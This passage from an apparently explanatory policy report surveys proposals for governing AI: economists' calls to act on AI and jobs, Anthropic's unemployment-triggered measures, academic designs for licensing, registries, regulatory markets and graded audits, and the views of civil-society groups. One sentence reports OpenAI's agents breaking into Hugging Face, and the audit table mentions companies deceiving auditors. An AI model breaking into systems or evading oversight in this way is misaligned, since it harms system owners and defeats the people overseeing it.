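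Axios attributed the broad agreement to the letter's "tight and vague" text. The range of signatories makes it hard for a legislator to dismiss the letter as the view of one party or one school of economics. But readers cannot tell from the letter which signatories would support a tax on automated labour, a new statistics office or a regulator with power over AI companies. Krugman and Cowen would probably disagree about at least one of these.

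The letter's organisers and signatories emphasise different things. Acemoglu wants to redirect AI research because he sees the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Redirecting research might require an institution that influences what companies build. Cunningham wrote that economists were "driving in the fog" and called for a joint effort to bring clarity, which might need only better data.

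The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, criticized the letter for asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is strong against an agency that tells companies which kinds of AI to develop, since officials would have to guess which inventions will complement workers, but weak against a statistics office, which would help policymakers understand what they are doing. The letter could mean either kind of institution, so its supporters cannot fully answer him.

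### Anthropic's unemployment triggers

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) is much more specific. It first asks for better statistics, including compulsory reports from AI companies on how customers use their products and what happens to workers. It also proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects in each sector and warn policymakers when they should respond. Anthropic compares this unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created to help manage the economy after the Second World War. Finally, the framework asks states to modernise their unemployment insurance systems, many of which took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic.

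Further measures depend on the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent, with workers changing jobs rapidly | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used them up, possible limits on the pace of displacement |
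| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, and perhaps new taxes, a basic income or a wealth fund |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. If a worker's salary fell from $80,000 to $60,000, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself by getting people back to work sooner, but concedes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

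The investment accounts would give people shares in the economy, possibly including AI companies, before they lost their jobs. The accounts have to start early because they take time to grow. One that began with $1,000 and grew by 6 percent a year would hold only about $1,340 after five years. Anthropic accepts that accounts alone could not make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

The most unusual proposal is for the second level. If unemployment reached about 10 percent and the economy could not adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage how fast AI displaces workers. As in the two-company race, these measures would work only if they applied to every firm. Anthropic cites a paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that a government with imperfect ways to compensate people harmed by a disruptive technology may do better to steer the technology or stagger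 its introduction.

The unemployment rate is a clear but unreliable trigger. In a town with a labour force of 100, of whom 5 are unemployed, AI might take another 5 people's jobs. If those people keep looking for work, unemployment rises to 10 percent. If they stop looking, official statistics no longer count them in the labour force, and the rate is 5 out of 95, or 5.3 percent. Anthropic therefore wants governments to also watch labour-force participation, underemployment and wages, but it sets no thresholds for them.

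A 10 percent trigger could also come late. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent would put about 8.5 million more people out of work. A banking crisis could cause the same rise. Longer unemployment benefits would help in either case, but limits on the use of AI would do little to fix a banking crisis.

Anthropic is least definite about the worst case. It lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but says it is not ready to advocate any of them. It promises to pay its "fair share" without proposing an amount. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* called the framework "a concept of a plan", which is fair for the worst case but not for the other two levels. Anthropic also pledged $200 million for economic research and policy trials, and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme.

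### Should AI's victims get special help?

A programme only for workers displaced by AI would need a way to identify them. If an insurer adopts AI and cuts half its claims staff in a year of falling sales, it may be impossible to tell which workers lost their jobs to AI. The United States had this difficulty with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers displaced by foreign competition. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes OpenAI's proposed safety nets but warns that help for particular industries could repeat that programme's narrow eligibility rules. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* proposes repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead, because nobody yet knows which jobs AI will affect.

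*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu 2025) combines the two approaches. Workers displaced by AI would get benefits for longer, retraining and wage insurance, while everyone would get a small cash payment funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce throughout the economy. Only the support for displaced workers would still need a test of who counts as displaced by AI.

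Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, oppose any expansion of the safety net, arguing that past programmes failed and that new ones could leave millions of workers idle. Anthropic cites research from the Great Recession and the pandemic which found that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. That is good evidence about a temporary shock, but it cannot show what would happen if support lasted for many years.

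### Economists who doubt the premise

Many economists do not expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* survey, taken a month before the letter, in which eight of 16 leading economists expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reported that most of the experts interviewed for its author's podcast series doubted that AI would cause mass long-term unemployment, but expected most jobs to change a great deal.

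Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, contrasted this with Amodei's repeated warnings. The two positions are compatible, since Amodei's warnings were about the future and McCrory was describing what had happened so far.

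The total may also hide losses among particular groups. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that Brynjolfsson's data on 4.6 million workers show employment shrinking by more than 4 percent a year among people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. But there is no agreed measure of exposure. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they differed most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. Measures based on what AI could do in theory gave higher figures than those based on records of what workers use it for.

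This uncertainty strengthens the case for measures that would be useful anyway, such as better statistics and unemployment insurance that works. The case for limiting how fast companies adopt AI is much weaker until there is evidence of serious harm.

### One institution for lost jobs and catastrophes?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes a single body to handle both AI's economic effects and its safety. Anthropic called its two frameworks "two sides of the same challenge" but gave them different rules, and OpenAI put its economic and safety ideas in separate halves of its paper.

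The two tasks need different staff and powers. An agency that blocks the cyber model can prevent attacks that no earlier model could help with, but blocking one model would save few jobs if employers could do the same work with an older or cheaper one. Safety testers may have to keep their findings secret and act within days, whereas an office that tracks employment should publish its data and may need months to tell a trend from an ordinary bad quarter.

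A government that both owned part of an AI company and regulated it would have a conflict of interest. Suppose the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and blocking a model would cut the company's value by a tenth. At the valuation reported in July, blocking the model would cost the government about $4 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) made the general point that a stake would give the government an interest in whether OpenAI could release a model.

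*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, proposes a fund that would own half of each large AI company and hold half the seats on its board, so that the government could block harmful decisions from inside. This would give the public much more power than OpenAI's fund would, including over models used only in-house. But the fund's income would depend on the companies' success, so its directors would have a financial reason to approve a profitable but dangerous model. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that publicly built AI would be better and could put competitive pressure on private companies. Its example, the Swiss model Apertus, is far more transparent than the leading commercial models but much less capable.

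Separate institutions would still have to share information, because both would need to know what a few AI companies are building and how customers use it. Congress would also have to decide whose order prevailed when they conflicted, since a safety agency might approve a model that a labour agency wanted to delay. Anthropic leaves unclear whether its limits on displacement would apply to AI developers or to the businesses that adopt AI. If they applied to thousands of employers, they would be a job for a labour department, and a frontier AI regulator could contribute little beyond its data.

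OpenAI's paper partly addresses the foreign open-weight model, which most American plans handle badly. Its "model-containment playbooks" would prepare a coordinated response for cases in which a dangerous model's parameters are already public. The playbooks could not recall the copies, but hospitals and banks might be better prepared for attacks. The paper's proposals would still not cover the hiring tool. They would give workers a formal say in how their employers use AI, but that would not extend to rejected applicants.

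## What institutions have academics designed?

Several ideas in the company plans appeared earlier in academic papers. In 2017 a Justice Department lawyer proposed licensing dangerous algorithms, and by the end of 2019 two researchers had described a market of competing private regulators. Academics have since designed a national register of models and a graded system of audits. The designs differ mainly in how much a government has to know. A licensing agency must judge whether a model is safe, while a registry only has to record that it exists. Regulatory markets and most audits leave much of the technical judgement to private firms, and the government's main job is to make sure those firms act honestly.

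### Approval before release

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that would have to approve the most dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. Tutt worked at the US Justice Department but wrote in a personal capacity. Tutt first argued that courts may be unable to tell why an algorithm produced a bad result. If a program that screens job applicants rejects too many women, for example, the cause could be a programming error, biased training data or chance.

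The agency would first sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, and leave most of them alone. It would then set a performance standard for each risky use. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate on American roads in 2012. A hiring program could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent among the applicants it favoured. If it shortlisted 50 of every 100 men, for example, it would have to shortlist at least 40 of every 100 women. The agency could also approve a product for limited use, such as a cruise-control program for highways only, and punish anyone who sold it for other uses.

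Standards like these are clear, though they can require a lot of testing. A car would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet the self-driving standard. The bigger difficulty is that each standard applies to one particular use, and a general-purpose model has thousands.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adapted licensing to general-purpose models by concentrating on severe dangers to public safety. Markus Anderljung works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and his co-authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies. Experts, companies and consumer representatives would write safety standards. A developer would check its model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably people can control it, and outside experts would test it too. The results would determine whether the developer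 could release the model freely, with safeguards or not at all. The developer would keep its licence only while it met the standards, and would have to repeat the assessment if someone discovered a new ability after release.

The paper also considers requiring a licence to develop a model, because a model can be stolen or used internally before release. A developer might need good security and a risk assessment before starting a new training run. Similar rules already apply to American aircraft makers, which need a special certificate to fly an experimental plane, and to laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens, which must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

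Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules could not control. In 2023, they thought it might be excessive for the models that existed then. They worried that early rules would become outdated, that inexperienced officials would depend on the industry, and that compliance costs would protect the largest companies. Their remedies include frequent updates to the rules, subsidies for small developers, and a waiting period before officials can take jobs at the companies they regulated.

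Since then, Claude Mythos has strengthened the evidence of danger, but there are still no agreed tests for several of the worst risks. An agency that had to issue licences without such tests might end up only checking paperwork, which the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* calls "check-box certification". The White House also shows little support for licensing. The Hoover Institution pointed out that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models explicitly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.

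### A register that customers must check

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that the first step in regulation should be to find out who is building the most powerful models, which a government can do even if it cannot yet say what a safe model looks like. Gillian Hadfield held a chair at the University of Toronto and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publisher.

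Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, the most advanced model at the time, would tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities. They would not have to hand over the model or pass any test. The office would keep the information confidential, unlike the public database the EU was then planning. A developer that lied or left out too much would at least lose its registration, and using an unregistered model would be illegal.

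*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains how customers would enforce the rule. A business that bought access to an AI model without checking the model's registration would face penalties, just as employers do if they hire people without checking their right to work. Foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted American customers. Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, suggests that software might repeat the check every time a customer's program uses the model. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration and quickly stop most commercial use.

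Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". A developer would not need permission to start, but the government could suspend the model at any time, and every hospital or bank that relied on it would lose it at once. The law would therefore need written grounds for a suspension and a fast appeal, or officials could repeat June's abrupt withdrawal of Fable 5.

The registry's main weakness is that it records only what developers know. A company that has never tested whether its model can help with biological weapons has nothing to disclose about that risk. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, a group that includes Hadfield, would also require a report only before public deployment, so a model used only in-house would not have to be reported. Hadfield lists internal use among the questions still to be settled.

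China already has registries for algorithms and chatbots. Hadfield found it striking that the United States had none specifically for AI, although it registers cars, pesticides and medical devices.

### A market for regulation

Governments often rely on industry standards bodies for technical rules. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that this works badly for AI. The main standard from the International Organization for Standardization, for example, requires a company to choose its own fairness objectives and document its progress, but doesn't specify how fair its system has to be. When standards bodies do set detailed rules, engineers who mostly work for the industry make political choices about matters like discrimination. The public also has to pay to read the standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards.

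Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. He and Hadfield first set out their alternative in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and a law journal published the latest version in 2026. A regulatory market would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, develop ways to achieve it and apply for licences.
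3. The government licenses several of them and requires every company in the field to hire one.
4. The private regulator monitors its clients, orders changes and can fine them.
5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

Companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete to be cheaper and less disruptive. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because the government would hold them all to the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope that profit would draw investors and engineers into inventing better methods, such as software that checks a sample of a bank's automated decisions for unfairness. They doubt that governments could develop such tools, even if they managed to hire the engineers.

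The same firms could work in many countries. In one of the paper's examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for bias. Some examine the training data, others run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company could then enter several markets by satisfying a single regulator, and the countries would not have to agree on common rules.

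Hadfield and Clark describe a market in which firms would test whether frontier AI models could help people make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. A group of experts would license firms whose methods justified "high confidence" that a model would not significantly help terrorists make such weapons. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and raise the standard as attackers' methods improved.

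A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, borrowed part of this idea. It proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certification help protect those developers from some lawsuits. Supporters of similar schemes call these bodies independent verification organisations. Hadfield and Clark would require companies to hire a regulator, whereas the bill relied on the legal protection to encourage them to seek certification. A careless certificate would therefore both mislead customers and weaken victims' claims. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) places regulatory markets on a range of options from complete self-governance to government mandates with punitive enforcement.

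### Shopping for a lenient regulator

A company that chooses its own regulator may choose the least demanding one. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite as warnings the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing.

The threat of losing a licence has to outweigh the business a regulator can win by being lenient. Suppose leniency attracts three more clients who each pay $1 million a year, and losing the licence would cost the regulator $10 million. Leniency is profitable if the chance of losing the licence each year is below 30 percent. The government therefore has to inspect often enough to catch lenient regulators and be willing to close them down. Hadfield and Clark point out that the government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that honest regulators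 would have a reason to report cheating competitors. They also suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. Easier switching keeps prices down, but it also helps a company leave a strict regulator. Assigning regulators at random, as Anthropic suggests for its evaluators, would prevent companies from choosing a lenient one but remove much of the competition between regulators.

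These safeguards work best when failures are frequent enough to measure. A government can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under two regulators within months, but it can't do this for catastrophes. Suppose each of a strict regulator's five clients has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and each of a lenient regulator's five clients has a 2 percent chance. After ten years, there is a 61 percent chance that the strict regulator's clients have caused no disaster, and a 36 percent chance that the lenient regulator's clients have caused none. Both regulators could easily have spotless records. This is presumably why the experts in the biological weapons example would judge a firm's methods. But to judge methods, the government needs much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

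Frontier AI may also have too few developers to support competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three developers could not support several, and there are only about five at the frontier. A regulatory market is better suited to self-driving cars or hiring software.

### Which tests should governments run themselves?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether public or private bodies should audit advanced AI. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the Hertie School in Berlin, studied nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. They divided each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies tended to do more of this work when the information was sensitive, companies' claims were costly to check, the risks were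 uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and officials assess only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues would therefore have government testers examine the most dangerous abilities of AI models, especially where this requires access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit security and management and run "black-box" tests, in which the tester sends prompts and sees only the answers. Officials would check the firms' work.

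The study describes who does the auditing in each industry, but not how well the auditing works. It counts aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The recommendation also requires a much larger public body than the United States has now. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. At $200,000 each per year, 200 employees would cost $40 million, four times the reported budget of the government's testing centre.

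### Four levels of audit

An audit can mean three weeks of sending prompts to a chatbot or years of access to everything a company does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that the public knows how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that investment comes soon.

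| Level | Length and access | What it could miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to key systems, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
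| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, power to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced companies. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can miss dangers elsewhere. For example, a company's public chatbot might pass easily while a research model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions runs on its internal network. Findings can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or adds a tool, so each report should state the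 conditions that would invalidate it.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to audits. A $5 million audit would cost 1 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earned $500 million a year, the threshold in both California's law and Anthropic's plan. It will be harder to give auditors deep access without exposing trade secrets, and to detect hidden training runs. A company could probably keep its promise under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor by commissioning a limited audit, in which the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

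Auditors who depend on their clients for income face the same temptation as private regulators. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the non-profit's standards.

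### Are these designs feasible?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, many of them at Stanford University, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), and concluded that none is a complete solution. They describe a "regulatory alignment problem", in which a rule fails to reduce the risk it was written for or creates new ones. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, uses licensing as its main example. A licensing scheme needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take years to establish. It could then weaken both safety and competition if small developers and safety researchers could not afford to comply. According to the summary, many of these concerns also apply to disclosure, registration and auditing.

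The criticism of licensing still holds at the end of 2026, because nobody has devised the standard a company would have to meet to get a licence. Audits have a milder version of the same problem, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety policy without knowing whether the policy is good enough. Registration is the easiest to set up but does the least to prevent harm. Disclosure relies on someone else to act on what the company reveals.

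A government could introduce the designs in stages. Hadfield thinks a registry could be the starting point for any later agency, and Anderljung and colleagues would begin with standards and reporting. Officials would use the registry to decide what to audit, then use the audits to decide what to license. But if the registry and audit stages took two years each, the government would issue its first licence after four years, and developers would have released several generations of models by then.

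### How separate are academics from AI companies?

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an AI company among their affiliations: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at the research laboratory of Cohere, a Canadian developer. A ninth worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

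People also move between AI companies and outside research organisations. Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe were at OpenAI when they contributed to the 2023 licensing paper, and had left for research organisations by the time they worked on the 2026 auditing paper. Anton Korinek, another lead author of the 2023 paper, now leads economic research at Anthropic. Critics and proponents also overlap, as Cuéllar co-wrote both the registry proposal and the Stanford-led article that questions registries.

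*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, none of whom lists a frontier developer as an employer. But some work for organisations that would gain from compulsory audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. That interest is less worrying than an interest in avoiding audits, but it could still encourage audits that cost more than they are worth.

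Company ties are a poor guide to how strict a proposal is. The licensing paper, with four authors from OpenAI, considered requiring a government licence even to develop a model. OpenAI's own plan, three years later, would not let the government block a release. Both large papers say that authorship does not commit anyone's employer. Company ties also don't determine which harms a proposal covers. The licensing paper concentrates on catastrophes, as the company plans do, but Hadfield and Clark repeatedly use discrimination in hiring as an example.

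The categories "academic" and "industry" overlap, so a legislator should not count agreement between them as independent confirmation. Neither of the two large papers has an author from a union or consumer group, although Anderljung and colleagues would have consumer representatives help write the standards.

### The four test systems under a licence and in a regulatory market

The licence here is the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, for both development and deployment. The regulatory market is Hadfield and Clark's.

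Under the licence, the developer of the cyber model would have to show the agency before release that its safeguards were good enough, and the agency could refuse permission. In a regulatory market, the developer would hire a testing firm licensed for cyber risks, and the firm could order changes. If the developer disliked the orders, it could look for another firm. The government would act mainly against the testing firm, possibly after the model was on sale.

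The development licence deals with the in-house model better than any of the company plans. The developer would need approval before training it, so the government would know about the model even if no customer ever used it. But an agency might struggle to judge the risks of a model that did not yet exist. A regulatory market could cover the model too, since the developer's duty to hire a testing firm need not depend on a release. But the government would have little evidence of its own about what happened inside the company, and would rely heavily on a firm that the company pays.

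Neither design could do much about the foreign open-weight model. Its developer could ignore an American licence, and a company that gives its model away has little reason to pay for a private regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their market would not stop bad actors from using models whose parameters are already public. Governments could at least require domestic businesses that build products on the model to hire a regulator or, under Hadfield's registry proposal, to check that the model is registered.

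The hiring tool would not need a frontier licence, though Tutt's older design could have kept it off the market until it met the 20 percent limit. The tool is the best candidate of the four for a regulatory market. Thousands of employers use such software, enough to support several competing regulators, and the government could check the regulators' results by comparing how often applicants from different groups reach the shortlist. Rejected applicants would benefit without having to prove why the software rejected them.

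## What do consumer, labour and civil-rights groups want from an AI regulator?

Consumer, labour and civil-rights groups mostly want governments to regulate AI where it affects people, such as in job applications, hospital wards and police investigations. They ask for proof that a product works before a company sells it, a say for the people it affects, and penalties large enough to change a company's behaviour. Governments could meet these demands without a single AI regulator, and some groups put more effort into defending the laws that existing agencies enforce.

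### Whom would a frontier regulator leave out?

In July 2025, more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan to oppose the AI plan that the Trump administration was about to publish. The AI Now Institute, one of the organisers, listed members including the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, the Consumer Federation of America and the racial-justice group Color Of Change. The coalition has since grown to more than 130 organisations, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan*.

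The members want good jobs, affordable clean energy, safe online spaces for children and relief from technology monopolies. Their most unusual demand is that teachers, workers, health-care providers, parents and the communities most affected drive decisions about where and how institutions use AI, and be able to decide that some systems should never be used. OpenAI's industrial policy paper would also give workers a say, but not a right to refuse. Cathy Kennedy, president of the union National Nurses United, told ConsumerAffairs that nurses support AI when it improves care, but not when it turns patients into "guinea pigs".

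The coalition leaves the "concrete pathways" to its members' separate work, so a legislator could not draft a bill from its statement. It also does not specify what happens when the affected groups disagree, for example if parents want a tutoring program that teachers reject.

One argument against a narrow regulator depends on the distinction between users and subjects in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Users buy and operate an AI product, as employers, banks and police forces do, while subjects are the people they use it on, who often have less power and may not know that AI is involved. Market pressure protects users much better than subjects, because an employer that dislikes its hiring software can switch suppliers but a rejected applicant cannot.

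Ordinary software can harm the people it is used on. The institute objects to thresholds based on training compute because risk depends heavily on where someone uses a system, and it noted in 2024 that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempted every model then in operation. In *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, similarly complained that the White House's recommendations to Congress failed to address any of AI's most pressing harms.

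### Why these groups distrust the company plans

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told the *Guardian* that OpenAI's April paper had "a lot of the sounds of wanting more regulatory oversight", but that the company had lobbied for an administration hostile to regulation. Her co-director, Amba Kak, thinks public fear means AI companies can no longer oppose every rule, so they look for the next best option.

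Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, is especially critical of voluntary schemes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's federal AI policy work, responded in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the incident should end the illusion that such initiatives can replace government rules. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a letter warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks, the organisation's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused the industry of fighting the safeguards that would help.

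A company's lobbying is good evidence of its intentions, but it doesn't make the company's proposals bad. A law requiring outside testing would bind OpenAI whatever its motives. The criticism is strongest where a plan leaves decisions to the company. OpenAI's plan, for example, would let it decide whether to release a model that CAISI considers dangerous.

Advocacy groups don't trust the government to act in private either. On 9 September, a coalition urged President Trump to release the confidential framework for reviewing frontier models, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Civil-society groups warned about ad hoc executive action in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

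### What they take from the drug regulator

The AI Now Institute asked a group of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists whether the United States needs a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI. Many answered "No, at least not in that exact form". The institute takes no position on creating a new agency, but it thinks several of the FDA's methods would suit AI.

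The FDA acquired its main powers after disasters. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962 it also required proof of efficacy, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in countries that approved it. Companies have a strong reason to produce this evidence because they need approval. The FDA has much less power once a drug is on the market, when the agency relies on reports of side effects, monitoring of health records and recalls.

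AI companies mainly propose testing for danger. The institute also wants proof of benefit, because a regulator cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what people get in return. Suppose 300 of 1,000 job applicants could do a job well, and a hiring program shortlists 100. A random shortlist would include about 30 good candidates. If the program's shortlist includes 33, it is hardly better than chance, and even a small amount of discrimination would outweigh the benefit. If it includes 70, the employer gains much more, and the regulator would find it harder to weigh that gain against any discrimination.

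FDA staff and the manufacturer agree beforehand on how to measure success. When the real outcome takes years, they may accept a quicker substitute, such as a shrinking tumour instead of long-term remission. A regulator of hiring software could use managers' ratings after three months instead of performance over several years. But if the managers are prejudiced, their ratings will be biased, and a biased program could pass.

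This method works best for a product with a known purpose. The institute doubts that it would work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their harms in advance. The institute would at least require documentation of these models and their training data, so that firms building products on them can test those products properly. It suggests that financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide for the rest of the models' regulation.

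*Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, gave more support to applying the FDA's approach to general-purpose models themselves. Stein and Dunlop also discussed the limits of the comparison in *An FDA for AI?*, published by Tech Policy Press. Whether a regulator should examine the model or the finished product depends partly on the harm. Evaluators can measure a general-purpose model's skill at cyberattacks before anyone builds a product on it, but they can't measure whether it discriminates in hiring until someone decides how to rank the applicants. A regulator could therefore test the model for a few dangerous abilities and examine everything else in the finished product.

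The FDA also shows the risk of a regulator relying on industry money. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. It meets public groups much less often. An AI regulator would probably also need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose products it would be examining.

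Requiring approval before sale also conflicts with the People's AI Action Plan's aim of weakening technology monopolies. The institute accepts that the FDA's requirements reduce competition between drug companies. A start-up that made software for hiring or lending would also have to pay for trials.

### A new agency or stronger old ones?

Existing agencies have already used their powers against automated discrimination. The Justice Department sued Meta over software that let advertisers target housing ads by characteristics such as race, and a 2022 settlement required the company to build a new system. That year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using complex software did not excuse them from explaining why they had refused credit. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms trained on illegally collected data.

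Public Citizen's work largely follows this approach. In a comment to the White House science office, Public Citizen (2025) defended laws on children's privacy, securities fraud and environmental review against proposals for "AI-specific flexibility". Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence* lists model state laws on children's chatbots and on AI in health care, and a call for the Federal Trade Commission to turn its investigation of chatbots into enforceable rules. *From Principles to Policy* (Branch, 2025), the group's testimony to a House committee, addressed AI in financial services.

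| | Scope | Mandate | Accountability | New agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute's study of the FDA | AI products, according to their use; documentation of general-purpose models | Proof of safety and benefit before sale; possibly recalls and bans on people or firms that break the law | Advisory committees that could include affected communities; protection from industry funding | No position |
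| Public Citizen | Children, health care, finance and other sectors | Enforcement of existing laws; new state laws | Binding public rules in place of voluntary promises | Mostly existing agencies and states |
| People's AI Action Plan | Work, schools, hospitals, policing, energy, monopolies | Not specified, but includes refusing some uses altogether | Workers, parents and affected communities drive decisions | Not specified |

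The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office takes a similar approach, with separate legislation on workers, children, civil rights, health care, the environmental effects of data centres and the sharing of AI's wealth. Data centres show why a single AI regulator might be the wrong body for all of this. KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution, who spoke at the coalition's launch, is worried about their effects on neighbouring communities. Environmental agencies already know how to measure air pollution around a data centre, which testing a model would not detect.

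Relying on existing agencies makes enforcement depend on who is president. The three enforcement examples above involve powers that an administration can decline to use. A right to sue is more durable, because an injured person can go to court when an agency won't act. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Suing for damages would work better if employers had to tell applicants when they use AI.

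### Would a narrow body work better?

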